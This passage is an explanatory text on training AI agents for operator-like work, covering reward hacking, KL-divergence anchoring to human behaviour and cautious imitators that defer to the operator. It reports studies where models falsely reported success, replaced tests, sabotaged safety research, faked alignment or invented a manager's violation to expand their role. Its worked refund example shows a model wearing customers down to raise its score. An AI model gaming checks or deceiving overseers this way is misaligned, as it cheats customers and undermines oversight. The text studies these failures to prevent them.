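Bakhtin and colleagues explain this by the game having several workable conventions. Suppose two allies have armies north and south of a city, and can take it if one army attacks and the other supports the attack. Either army can take either role, but if both attack or both support, the allies get nothing. Self-play has to settle on one arrangement, and because the reward is the same for either, chance can decide which. An agent that has learned "the northern army attacks" will work perfectly with partners who have learned the same, but will fail every time with partners who have learned "the southern army attacks", because both armies will attack or both will support.

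Cornelisse and colleagues point out that in driving, also, an agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Their self-play agent, trained without human data, collided in 1.0% of simulated trips when driving among copies of itself and 2.7% when driving among recordings of human drivers. The recorded cars couldn't react to it, so some of those collisions were unavoidable, but the researchers judged the agent at fault in 2.1% of trips. They and others have since kept driving and Diplomacy agents close to human behaviour during self-play training.

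A refund model could develop its own conventions too. Suppose the shop trains it in a simulation where another copy of the model runs the warehouse. The two copies start using an empty notes field to signal that a returned item has arrived in good condition, because leaving the field empty takes no time. Refunds in the simulation are quick and accurate, but in the real warehouse an empty field means that nobody has opened the parcel yet, so the model pays refunds on parcels that may not contain the item.

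The handler's standard covers more than making the right decisions. Someone else has to be able to pick up her files when she is ill, and the warehouse has to understand her notes. A score based on finished refunds doesn't measure this unless the shop includes it.

### Learning to exploit the score

In the Diplomacy experiments, the score measured what the researchers wanted, which was winning. Scores for office work are usually cruder measures of what the operator wants, so training can reward a model for raising its score without doing better work.

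In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested this with 32 real sets of regulations whose loopholes the authorities had later closed. They removed the fixes and trained a language model on each set. The model read the rules and the scoring method, then proposed a strategy, and another AI simulated the outcome. Nobody asked the model to look for loopholes. Whenever a strategy exploited one, the researchers added a rule against it and continued the training.

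The trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes, and 91% of the strategies it found matched a loophole that the authorities had closed. These strategies obeyed the rules as written while defeating their purpose. The model found these loopholes partly because of what it already knew, since an untrained copy with the same number of attempts found 54%. Adding rules didn't solve the problem, because training kept turning up subtler loopholes.

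A team led by Pin-Yu Chen at IBM presented related experiments at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The team built four training tasks with loopholes, which IBM Research describes in *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*. In one task, a model answered questions and then reported whether its answers were right. When audits were rare, models learned to report success whether or not their answers were right. In another, the score for a summary depended on how many words it shared with a reference text, and capable models produced summaries that scored well but were less useful to read.

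IBM Research reports that nearly all the models learned to exploit the loopholes, often while also improving at the real task. The shop would find this combination hard to detect, because if its refund model gets better at spotting fraud and also learns to mark unresolved complaints as resolved, all the figures on the manager's screen will improve.

A model can pick up the habit of cheating from the operator's own records. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle written as a small program with a test. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the test or the numbers. Only two of the eight models that the researchers trained directly to pass the test learned to cheat.

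Before starting reinforcement learning again, the researchers trained the models that hadn't cheated to imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats. The models hardly cheated after this imitation, but several started within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. It always cheated by replacing the test, although the puzzles were within its abilities. Others cheated less than 20% of the time, and one 8-billion-parameter model from Meta barely cheated.

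A refund model is usually trained in the same order, first by cloning and then with a reward. If the handler took a shortcut in 1.2% of her 40,000 cases, her log contains 480 examples of it. The clone might not take the shortcut when the shop tests it, but start doing so during later training. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, removing all the cheats before the imitation stage kept cheating near zero and gave the best results on the real puzzles. Doing the same in refund work requires someone to recognise the shortcuts, which means asking the handler.

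### How far the habit spreads

Exploiting one loophole seems to make a model more likely to exploit others. Khalifa and colleagues gave their trained models ordinary programming problems and looked at the solutions that passed the visible tests. For one model, 3% of these solutions were cheats before any of the training, and 38% were after it. The models couldn't replace the test here, so they wrote the expected answers into their programs. They had learned something more general than a particular trick, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as a tendency to reorganise behaviour around whatever an imperfect evaluator rewards most reliably.

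IBM Research also reports that models that had learned one exploit found others more quickly, and that a model trained to imitate a cheating model cheated more itself. However, how readily cheating spreads depends on the model. In tests described in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models exploited unfamiliar loopholes more often after training on other loopholes, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked to.

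More alarmingly, learning to cheat on tests may lead to misconduct that has nothing to do with tests. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models about ways to cheat, then trained them on real programming tasks from the company's own training. The models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to accept their training goals. The experiments on insecure code had produced a similar effect by training models to imitate examples, but here it came from training them only to score higher.

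Researchers outside Anthropic have had mixed results trying to reproduce this. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, used open models. A reader of their results pointed out that misconduct remained rare on every test except one, in which the model could frame a colleague. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat but did not go on to serious misconduct.

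In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to cheat. The runs that learned to cheat were cheating nearly every time by the end of training, and their misconduct on other tests also rose. In one of these tests, a model working as a trading assistant could invent a violation by a human manager so that the firm would expand the AI's role. Misconduct did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat.

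Anthropic had found that one sentence could keep cheating from leading to other misconduct, and Jose and Stastny confirmed it. They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but its other misconduct stayed about as low as in models that had never learned to cheat. Similarly, training a model to write insecure code has been found to do no wider harm when the user has asked for it. However, Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from giving their models such permission.

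Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model the same idea in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that said such cheating helps developers find flaws. The model's answers came to favor cheating, even under hostile questioning. But after the same reinforcement learning, it behaved worse than models that hadn't been trained on the documents, with misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The researchers suggest that documents can create a new association, as with the preferences for cheap or American things, but don't easily replace one the model already has. A shop therefore can't use its model's statements about the refund policy to predict how further training will change the model's behavior.

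The evidence suggests a refund model that learns to close complaints without resolving them will probably find other ways to make its figures look good. It is much less certain that the model would go on to blackmail the manager.

### Improvement or departure?

Suppose the shop has trained the refund model to reduce complaints and costs, and the model's decisions now differ from the handler's in two kinds of cases.

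The shop accepts reports of damage within fourteen days. The handler counts from the day the parcel left the warehouse, because that is the date on her screen. The model looks up the courier's records and counts from the day the parcel arrived. It approves a request from a woman who reported a cracked teapot sixteen days after dispatch but five days after delivery. The handler would have refused. When someone shows her the delivery date, she agrees with the approval at once and wishes she had been counting this way for years. The rule was meant to give customers two weeks with the goods, so the model applied it better than she did.

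The model has also started requesting extra documents. When a customer sends the receipt for a broken toaster, the model requests a photograph of the serial number, and then a clearer photograph. Many customers with small claims give up, their files close without a payment or a complaint, and the model's score rises. The shop's policy allows all of these requests, but they depart from the handler's standard. She asked for a photograph only when she doubted the claim, and she would say that the shop is keeping money it owes to honest people.

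Since both changes raise the model's score, the shop has to ask the handler which is which. She can settle the teapot case from one date in one file. The toaster case is harder because any single request for a clearer photograph looks reasonable, and she would have to see several hundred files together to notice that the customers with the smallest claims get the most requests.

Some disagreements would be harder still. The model might refuse a customer with a perfect receipt because of a faint pattern across three hundred accounts that suggests organised fraud. The handler can't see the pattern or check it in an afternoon, so she can't tell from her screen whether the model has learned to do her job better than she can or has found a new way to refuse people wrongly.

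## Does penalising departures from human behaviour keep the model in line?

The shop wants to keep the refund model's better way of counting the fourteen days and get rid of its needless requests for photographs, but it can't list every bad habit in advance. A common alternative is to keep training the model for a high reward but subtract points when it acts differently from the handler. The developer trains a clone to imitate her, freezes it, and uses it as an anchor policy, a fixed model of human behaviour that the training program compares with the refund model's choices.

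### How KL divergence measures a departure

KL divergence compares two policies in the same situation. For each action, divide the first policy's probability by the second's and take the logarithm. Then average the results, weighting each action by how often the first policy takes it:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all actions a of P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

Suppose the clone refuses 20% of requests like the one about the kettle, as the handler did, and the model refuses only 5% after further training. The divergence, with the model first, is 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.80) = −0.07 + 0.16 = 0.09. It would be zero only if the two policies were identical.

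The divergence is measured in nats, and Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of it as evidence. If someone watches a series of decisions without knowing whether the model or the clone is making them, the divergence is the average amount of evidence each decision gives for the right answer. At 0.09 nats, one decision gives very little evidence. Ten nats would shift the odds by a factor of about 22,000.

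Swapping the two policies changes the result, sometimes drastically.

| Clone refuses | Model refuses | KL(model ‖ clone) | KL(clone ‖ model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.22 | Infinite |
| 0% | 5% | Infinite | 0.05 |

Putting the model first makes the penalty heavy when the model does something the clone would almost never do, which suits a shop that fears strange new behaviour. If the shop wants the model to keep the handler's whole range of responses, it would put the clone first, because the penalty is then heavy when the model stops doing something the clone does.

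### Subtracting the penalty from the reward

Most developers of language models put the model first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective, which is to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ anchor)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. For a model that writes letters, the training program usually gives the reward once, at the end of the letter, and applies the penalty at each word, based on how much more likely the model was than the anchor to write that word.

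For a single decision, there is an exact formula for the policy that scores best. It multiplies the anchor's probability for each action by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. If the reward gives a refusal one point more than an approval, and the anchor refuses 20% of the time, the best policy refuses 22% of the time with β at 10, 40% with β at 1, and 97% with β at 0.2.

Because the anchor's probabilities are multiplied, an action with zero probability in the anchor stays at zero, whatever the reward. An action with a tiny probability can become the usual one if its reward is high enough. Two actions with the same reward keep the proportions they had in the anchor. If a helpful letter and an evasive one score equally well, and the handler wrote twenty helpful letters for each evasive one, the model will keep that ratio.

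The penalty is no longer universal. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects leave it out. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert also says that practice differs when the reward comes from a program that checks the model's answers.

### Half an hour of human driving

The best recent evidence for anchoring comes from the self-play driving agents described earlier, which drove well among copies of themselves but less well among recordings of people. Cornelisse and colleagues cloned human drivers from 200 nine-second recordings, half an hour in all, and froze the clone. They then trained another model from scratch by letting it drive every vehicle in simulated scenes for the equivalent of about 63 years. The model gained a point for reaching its destination and lost one for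 a collision or for leaving the road. In every situation it reached, it also received a small penalty for any difference between its action probabilities and the clone's.

The researchers tested the agents on 10,000 new scenes in which the other cars followed recordings of human driving. For comparison, they also tested a model that learned only by imitation.

| Training | Human driving used | Scenes with an at-fault collision | Scenes where it left the road |
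|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With half an hour of data, the anchored agent caused fewer than half as many collisions as an imitator with 52 days of data and an extra round of fine-tuning in simulation.

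However, the anchored agent left the road more often, so the share of trips it completed without a collision or leaving the road hardly changed, at 96.8% compared with 96.7% for the agent without an anchor. One possible reason is that the human records were imperfect in this simulator. When the researchers replayed the recorded driving using the limited set of movements available to the agents, the car left the road in about 1.2% of scenes. A refund model held to the handler's records could pick up her faults in the same way.

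The anchor changed how the agent drove more than it changed how often it succeeded. Anchored agents stayed further behind the car in front and gave way at junctions. Their average trip took 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds for agents that had learned from the reward to rush. Their collisions were also milder. An anchored agent's speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour in 2% of its at-fault collisions, compared with 23% for the agent without an anchor.

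The clone drove badly on its own, completing only 37% of trips safely among the recorded cars. The new model learned to drive from the reward, and the clone only had to influence its style. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) found something similar in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, with an earlier simulator and much less practice. Their anchor, also made from half an hour of driving, cut collisions with recorded traffic from 27.3% to 14.7% in new scenes, but the share of cars that left the road rose from 7.0% to 9.3%.

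The idea had already worked in Diplomacy. DORA, the agent trained purely by self-play, had learned conventions that other players didn't share. Some of the same researchers then built agents with a KL penalty for departing from a model of human play, both during training and when planning moves. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, these agents coordinated better with people.

The formula for the best policy shows why so little data can be enough in such cases. If two armies can take a city equally well whichever one attacks, both choices earn the same reward, so even a weak penalty makes the policy favour the one people use. Driving involves many similar choices. The shop's model could learn from a small sample of the handler's files that an empty notes field means nobody has opened the parcel, provided that writing a note barely reduces its reward.

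### A copy can be close to the person and still mislead

Cohen and colleagues show that a model can stay close to its anchor, which is only a copy of the operator, and still do things the operator never would. Suppose the handler would never delete a customer's account to make a complaint disappear. Her clone does not rule this out, and gives the action a probability of one in a thousand. If the trained model behaves exactly like the clone, its distance from the clone is zero. The handler's distance from the clone, measured with her first, is only about 0.001. But the distance from the model to the handler, measured with the model first, is infinite, because the model sometimes does something she never does.

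Despite the infinite distance, the model still deletes only one account in a thousand such cases. But the reward can increase that share. Deleting the account whenever one such case came up would add about 6.9 nats to the model's distance from the clone, and a large enough reward would outweigh that penalty. If the shop could measure the distance to the handler herself, no finite reward would outweigh the penalty.

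Behaviour cloning doesn't rule out actions the operator would never take, because a model can have a low training error and still assign a small probability to each of the many such actions.

When a model only imitates, these slips rarely matter, because a disaster would usually require many of them in the right order. Training for a reward removes that protection because it pushes the model to find and combine unlikely actions that score well.

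### Why more records don't close the gap

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues describes how large this problem could become with a very capable model. It assumes an ideal copy, which nobody could build, that takes a weighted average of the predictions of every program that might be producing the handler's decisions. A program's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length, and its weight then rises or falls with how well it predicts what she does.

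Suppose the shop has never sold a phone. For every program that predicts the handler well, there is a longer program that makes the same predictions until the first request about a phone arrives, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. The two make the same predictions on all 40,000 records, so the records give no reason to prefer either one, just as they gave no reason to prefer the rule about the receipt or the rule about the clock. The second program is at a disadvantage only because it is longer.

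If the extra instructions took 20 bits (real ones would need far more), each twin would have about a millionth of the weight of the original program. Together, the twins would keep about a millionth of the total weight, however many records the copy was trained on. When the first phone request arrived, the copy would therefore put the probability at about one in a million that the handler will now do anything for a high reward.

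A model that really does this incurs a total penalty of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, across all its later decisions. After a few decisions of this kind, the copy assigns a higher probability to more of them, so each further one adds almost nothing to the penalty. The model can also behave just like the copy until the phone arrives, and so use none of its allowance before then.

According to the theorem, after any event that has never happened before, some policy earns almost the highest possible reward while its total divergence from the copy stays below a fixed limit. That limit is the combined length of the shortest descriptions of the reward, the new event, and a number needed to search for a good policy, plus a small constant. The number depends on the target reward and on the probability the copy assigned to everything that has happened so far. The limit doesn't depend on the handler's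 character or on how long the model keeps working.

The number of records doesn't appear in the limit either. More records help only by using up simple events, so that the next new one takes longer to describe. This happens very slowly, because even the millionth request is new when it arrives, and "the millionth request" is a very short description. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any function a computer could calculate that grows without bound. They compare this with self-driving car companies, which have enormous amounts of data and still keep meeting new road conditions.

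The paper also considers another common measure, total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Limiting this distance would be worse than limiting KL divergence, because even with a perfect copy of a trustworthy person as the baseline, the model could shift probability straight to the actions with the highest reward, including ones the person would never take. A limit on KL divergence, with the model as the first argument, at least rules out any action to which the copy gives zero probability.

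The theorem proves that a bad policy exists within the limit, but training might not find it. The researchers say that today's systems are too weak to show the failure in full. Also, real clones are neural networks, which don't evaluate every possible program. The result is best taken as a warning against relying on a penalty alone when a model is good at finding unusual strategies. It is also a reason to doubt that a larger log of the handler's work would solve the problem.

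### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument in practice by training an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text, played the student and also served as the anchor. A separate program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward.

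The researchers first tried the usual penalty but couldn't find a strength that worked well. Once the agent had discovered a strategy that scored well enough, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they made the penalty strong enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. So they instead capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

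The agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to fall silent too, and the rating program scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many fit into one conversation. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more.

The trained model used most of its permitted divergence from Mixtral in the first few turns. A silent teacher is unlikely at the start of a conversation, but after several empty turns Mixtral predicts another one, so staying silent adds very little to the penalty. Some of the portfolio agents described earlier seemed to drift similarly, by copying the pattern of their own past behaviour.

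The researchers had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare the conversations. It rated the 20-nat agent better than plain Mixtral in only 11.3% of comparisons, and the 10-nat agent better in 15.3%. The 10-nat agent also usually beat the 20-nat agent. By this measure, more training for the reward made the teacher worse, though GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak model by current standards.

A difference of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the copy would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the copy had learned to predict, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the copy.

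They then doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total budget the same, so the agent could depart only half as far from Mixtral per token. The 10-nat agent was still silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often, though one might expect the tighter limit to make them behave more normally. A shop that measures the average penalty per word could miss a bad habit like this, because a model that switches to one early in a long case can have a very low average.

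The experiment included only a few training runs, and the researchers dropped one in which the agent hadn't learned much. It also didn't test whether the best strategies for a reward tend to be simple, which the theorem relies on. But the central step did occur. The agent found a simple pattern to which the anchor assigned a low probability, and it incurred the penalty once, for starting the pattern, because the anchor then predicted that the pattern would continue.

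### Why the anchor helped the drivers and not the teacher

The driving agents trained for 20 billion steps and the silent teacher for about 6 million, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference. It more likely comes from how much each could gain by departing from human behaviour. An agent that drives sensibly already earns nearly the full reward for driving, so it loses little by driving as people do. The teacher could earn more reward by staying silent than by teaching, and only the penalty discouraged it from doing so.

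Experiments in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) support this. The KL penalty helped language models a great deal when their reward came from an ordinary model of people's preferences, which can overrate unusual answers. When the reward came from a deliberately pessimistic model, they did better without the penalty. So the penalty can make up for some faults in a reward, but correcting the reward may be the better remedy.

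Penalising departures doesn't always make up for a faulty judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to score well with a weak AI judge, then had a much stronger one mark its answers. They tried four penalty strengths, the strongest a hundred times the weakest. The model learned similar ways of exploiting the weak judge at every strength.

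The driving tests also involved fairly familiar situations, since the new scenes came from the same collection of nine-second recordings as the training scenes. When Cornelisse and colleagues picked out the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the best anchored agents caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of them, compared with the usual 0.7% or so. An anchored agent that had practised in only ten scenes caused collisions in 14% of new ones, compared with 0.7% after 50,000 scenes. Both cases used the same half-hour of human driving, so the anchor could not make up for a lack of variety in the training scenes.

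A clone's behaviour in unfamiliar situations depends on how it was built, and the usual neural network can fail in the opposite way from the ideal copy. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that clones of robot movements became more certain of their predictions the further they got from the demonstrations, even though their predictions were worst there.

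For a quantity such as a steering angle, the penalty grows with the square of the difference between the model and the clone, divided by twice the square of the clone's spread. Suppose the car needs to steer 5 degrees away from what the clone predicts. This adds 0.5 to the penalty if the clone's spread is also 5 degrees, but 50 if the clone is wrongly confident and its spread is only half a degree. The larger penalty pulls the model hard towards a bad action and makes training slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues got much better results with a different kind of clone, which becomes less certain as situations get further from the demonstrations.

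Penalising departures from a clone of the operator blocks sensible responses to a new situation if the clone is overconfident, and leaves room for responses the operator would never choose if the clone gives many responses some probability. Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious copy that requests help when its predictions are uncertain. A penalty that worked for the refund model on kettles may not work the same way on phones.

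The two studies also put the KL terms in opposite orders. Cohen and colleagues put the model first, as most developers of language models do. Cornelisse and colleagues put the clone first, so their penalty mainly discouraged the driving agent from giving up things that people do. It would have done little to stop the agent from occasionally doing something people never do. If people never reverse down a motorway and the agent does it 5% of the time, the penalty is only 0.05.

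This order suits the problem of conventions, where the aim is to keep the model's behaviour recognisable to others. It also lets the model learn something the operator never did, such as emailing a customer when she would have phoned, without an infinite penalty. But the driving results provide little evidence about whether a penalty can rule out drastic new behaviour, which is the subject of the theorem. Neither study tried both orders. Swapping them would probably not have stopped the teacher from falling silent, because once a conversation is full of silences, the anchor also gives silence a high probability, and the divergence is small in either order.

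### Improvements can cost more than abuses

Even a perfect copy of the handler would model what she does, which isn't always what she would accept. The penalty can therefore be larger for a change she would welcome than for one she would hate.

She used to count the fourteen days from dispatch, so she always refused requests like the one about the cracked teapot. Suppose her clone approves them with a probability of 0.1%, and the improved model approves them 90% of the time. With the model first, the divergence is 5.9 nats. She sometimes asked for a photograph of a serial number. If the clone does so in 10% of cases like the broken toaster, and the model in 90%, the divergence is 1.8 nats. The penalty is more than three times as large for applying the rule properly as for wearing customers down. With the clone first, the divergences are 2.3 and 1.8 nats, so applying the rule properly still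 incurs the larger penalty.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports an experiment in which a program checked the model's answers during training and accepted both real solutions and cheats. In one setting, training without a penalty made cheats less common among the accepted answers. A strong KL penalty undid this improvement, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty had held the model to its original mix of real solutions and cheats, which was worse than the mix it would have reached without the penalty.

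*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a penalty from Laidlaw and colleagues that measures differences in how often the model reaches each situation and takes each action there, instead of comparing only its choices. This makes sense for a refund model, because a slightly higher chance of asking for another photograph can, after several rounds, lead to a very different set of closed files. But *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that penalties of this type often couldn't both prevent reward hacking and let the agent learn the best policy.

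Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, had more success with a narrower target. They suggest that a language model's default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, influences how it behaves in all its other roles. They used a KL penalty to preserve a chosen persona while reinforcement learning changed the rest. Reward hacking fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every set of instructions they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. So a penalty can prevent reward hacking in programming tasks with shortcuts, but those tasks are very different from a handler's judgement about customers.

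In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that anchoring an AI to human behaviour works only until someone wants it to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. A further reply was that rewards can be a good guide where past behaviour isn't, because a person could sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if they would never take some of the steps towards it.

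The teapot case supports this last reply, because the handler recognises the right result at once although she never produced it. But the toaster case shows why she can't just reward results that look good, since a closed file with no complaint looks good too. Cohen and colleagues accept that keeping a model close to human behaviour may limit how far it can surpass people. They aim for a system that is better than people by a decent margin and avoids catastrophe.

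One commenter also suggested checking for normal behaviour at several scales, from single words to a summary of the whole conversation. Mixtral gave each empty turn a high probability once the silence had started, but a summary such as "the teacher ignored the student throughout" would look odd to anyone. A summary of several hundred toaster files would look just as odd to the handler. Nobody in the discussion had tested whether a penalty on summaries would work.

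The shop still has to choose β. If it is too low, the requests for photographs continue, and if it is too high, the teapot decision goes back to a refusal. *MONA* (2025) points out that the right strength is hard to judge when the people in charge can't detect the reward hacking. The shop could raise β until the pointless requests stopped, but only if someone had already noticed them.

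## Can the model be made to ask the operator when it is unsure?

The claims handler could settle many of the refund model's doubtful cases in a few seconds each. The shop could let the model decide the requests it has good evidence for and pass the rest to her. But the model has to identify which requests to pass on, and it can be wrong without any sign of doubt.

The most complete theoretical answer is Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious imitator, which defers to the person it imitates when it is unsure. They designed it for work in which nobody can start again after a mistake, such as dealing with a client who may leave for good.

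### Many models of one handler

An ordinary clone has a single policy. The cautious imitator keeps a large collection of possible policies, each a different guess about how the handler decides. Each guess has a weight, which is the probability that it is the right one. For every request, the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks the guesses by weight and keeps the plausible ones. A guess stays in if its weight is at least a set fraction, α, of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
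2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the remaining guesses gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the probability left over, it hands the decision to the handler, and her answer changes the weights.

Suppose a customer sends a bank statement instead of a receipt, α is 0.05, and the imitator has three guesses about the handler.

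| Guess about the handler | Weight | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any good proof of purchase | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Prefers a receipt but is flexible | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Nearly always insists on a receipt | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lowest probability | | 0.2 | 0.1 |

All three guesses pass the test in step 1, so the imitator approves with probability 0.2, refuses with probability 0.1 and asks the handler with probability 0.7. A clone that averaged the three guesses would approve 77% of such requests, refuse the rest and never ask.

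Suppose the imitator asks and she approves. The imitator then multiplies each guess's weight by the probability of approval under that guess, and rescales the weights to add up to one. They become 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03. The third guess is now below the cut-off, so the lowest probabilities for the next request like this one are 0.7 and 0.1, and the imitator asks only 20% of the time.

The imitator asks the handler when its guesses about how she decides disagree with each other, but inconsistency in her decisions isn't enough to make it ask. Suppose every plausible guess has her approving 80% of requests like the one about the kettle. The lowest probabilities that any guess gives to approving and refusing are then 80% and 20%, which add up to 100%, so the imitator doesn't ask. It also learns only from her decisions, so a run of its own refusals doesn't raise its estimate of how often she refuses.

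This would solve the earlier puzzle about the receipt and the clock. The four rules disagree about the first Tuesday request without a receipt, so both lowest probabilities are zero and the imitator always asks. It asks again about a Friday request with a receipt, after which only the right rule is left. Nobody at the shop has to choose the two questions to ask her.

As long as the correct guess is among the plausible ones, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the operator would be to take it. If she would never delete a customer's account, the correct guess gives that action zero probability, and so does the imitator.

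Even with her answers included, the system doesn't copy her exactly. Suppose the first guess in the table is correct and she would refuse 10% of these requests. The imitator refuses 10% by itself and passes 70% to her, and she refuses a tenth of those, so the system refuses 17% in total instead of 10%. The difference shrinks as the imitator passes her fewer requests.

### A simulated travel agency

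Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the method on a simulated agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, she decides whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local food and a photogenic interior. Her probability of saying yes to a given feature for a given client is one-third, two-thirds or one. With four features and three clients, there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible versions of her, and the imitator considers them all.

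A client leaves if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the right one. So a client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after a single recommendation of a restaurant without one.

The simulation ran for 32,768 time steps. The first client needed a recommendation on about a quarter of them and the other two on a sixteenth each, so about 12,300 recommendations were due. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked the agent about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever left.

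The imitator was still cautious long after the start. At step 1,000 of one run, plausible guesses for the probability of one recommendation for the second client ranged from 11% to 44%, and the imitator used 11%.

The example is a fair illustration of the method but weak evidence about real work. Twelve numbers describe the agent completely. The imitator starts with a list that is certain to include the right description of her, but nobody could write such a list for the claims handler.

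### What the guarantees promise, and what they need

The paper proves that requests for help become rare. Specifically, if the probability of asking at each step is cubed and the results are summed over all steps, the expected total is finite. The imitator may still never stop asking. For example, a probability of 1/√n at the nth decision would satisfy the theorem, and the imitator would ask about 200 times in its first 10,000 decisions and 2,000 times in its first million.

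They also prove that an event which would be very unlikely with the operator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. Unlike the results on compounding errors, this one doesn't assume a limit on how bad a mistake can be. However, the upper bound on the imitator's probability falls far more slowly than the operator's own probability. If the handler has a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the shop, the theorem doesn't guarantee anything close to one in a billion for her imitator.

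The bounds in the proofs are also extremely loose. For the travel agency, if all the guesses start with equal weight, the formula limits the total of the cubed probabilities to about 2 × 10^50, while the simulation had only 32,768 steps. The imitator could have asked at every step without violating the theorem, so the good result there comes from the simulation and not from the proof.

The method depends on the true operator being among the guesses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that this is often unrealistic, and hope that a close approximation would do. The designer also has to set α well below the correct guess's starting weight, a number nobody knows. The chance of ever dropping the correct guess is at most α divided by that weight, or about five in a billion for the travel agency. A smaller α is safer, but it keeps more guesses under consideration, which leads to more requests.

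The results about events also assume that the world reacts to an action in the same way no matter who chose it. But customers might start writing different letters if they discover that a machine handles most refunds. The exact method would have to compare too many possible programs for any computer to run it for a real job.

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 discussion of the paper, Paul Christiano raised another concern about how often the imitator would need to ask. Suppose it has 1,000 guesses about the operator, one of them correct and each of the others wrong in a single, different case. Each answer from the operator then rules out only one guess, so the imitator may have to ask about 1,000 times. If the guesses are computer programs, the correct one could have a starting probability below one in 2^(10^14), and the number of requests would be absurdly large.

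Michael Cohen replied that real guesses wouldn't be so awkward, because most wrong descriptions of a person fail quickly and often. Each answer might rule out half of them, so ten answers would be enough for 1,000 guesses. Only treacherous guesses, which are accurate until a chosen moment and then go wrong, would remain. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, sketched a version that acts whenever one action has more weight behind it than the other, by a margin larger than the treacherous guesses could account for. Christiano agreed that this solved the problem for operators who always decide the same way, provided the treacherous guesses don't vastly outweigh the correct one. He thought there was a significant chance that they do, by a factor of 2^100 or more.

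### A stricter anchor

An ordinary clone is an unreliable anchor policy because it gives a small probability to things the handler would never do, and training for a reward can exploit this. Cohen and colleagues show that the cautious imitator would avoid this problem. If the correct guess about the handler is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than she does. A model's KL divergence from the imitator, with the model as the first argument, is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the handler, so limiting the first also limits the second.

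Counting only the lowest probability also deals with the programs that copy the operator perfectly until the first request about a phone and then do anything for a reward. Such a program can't make any action more likely, and the worst it can do is cause extra requests for help. Cohen and colleagues describe the rule as "Don't do anything I might never do".

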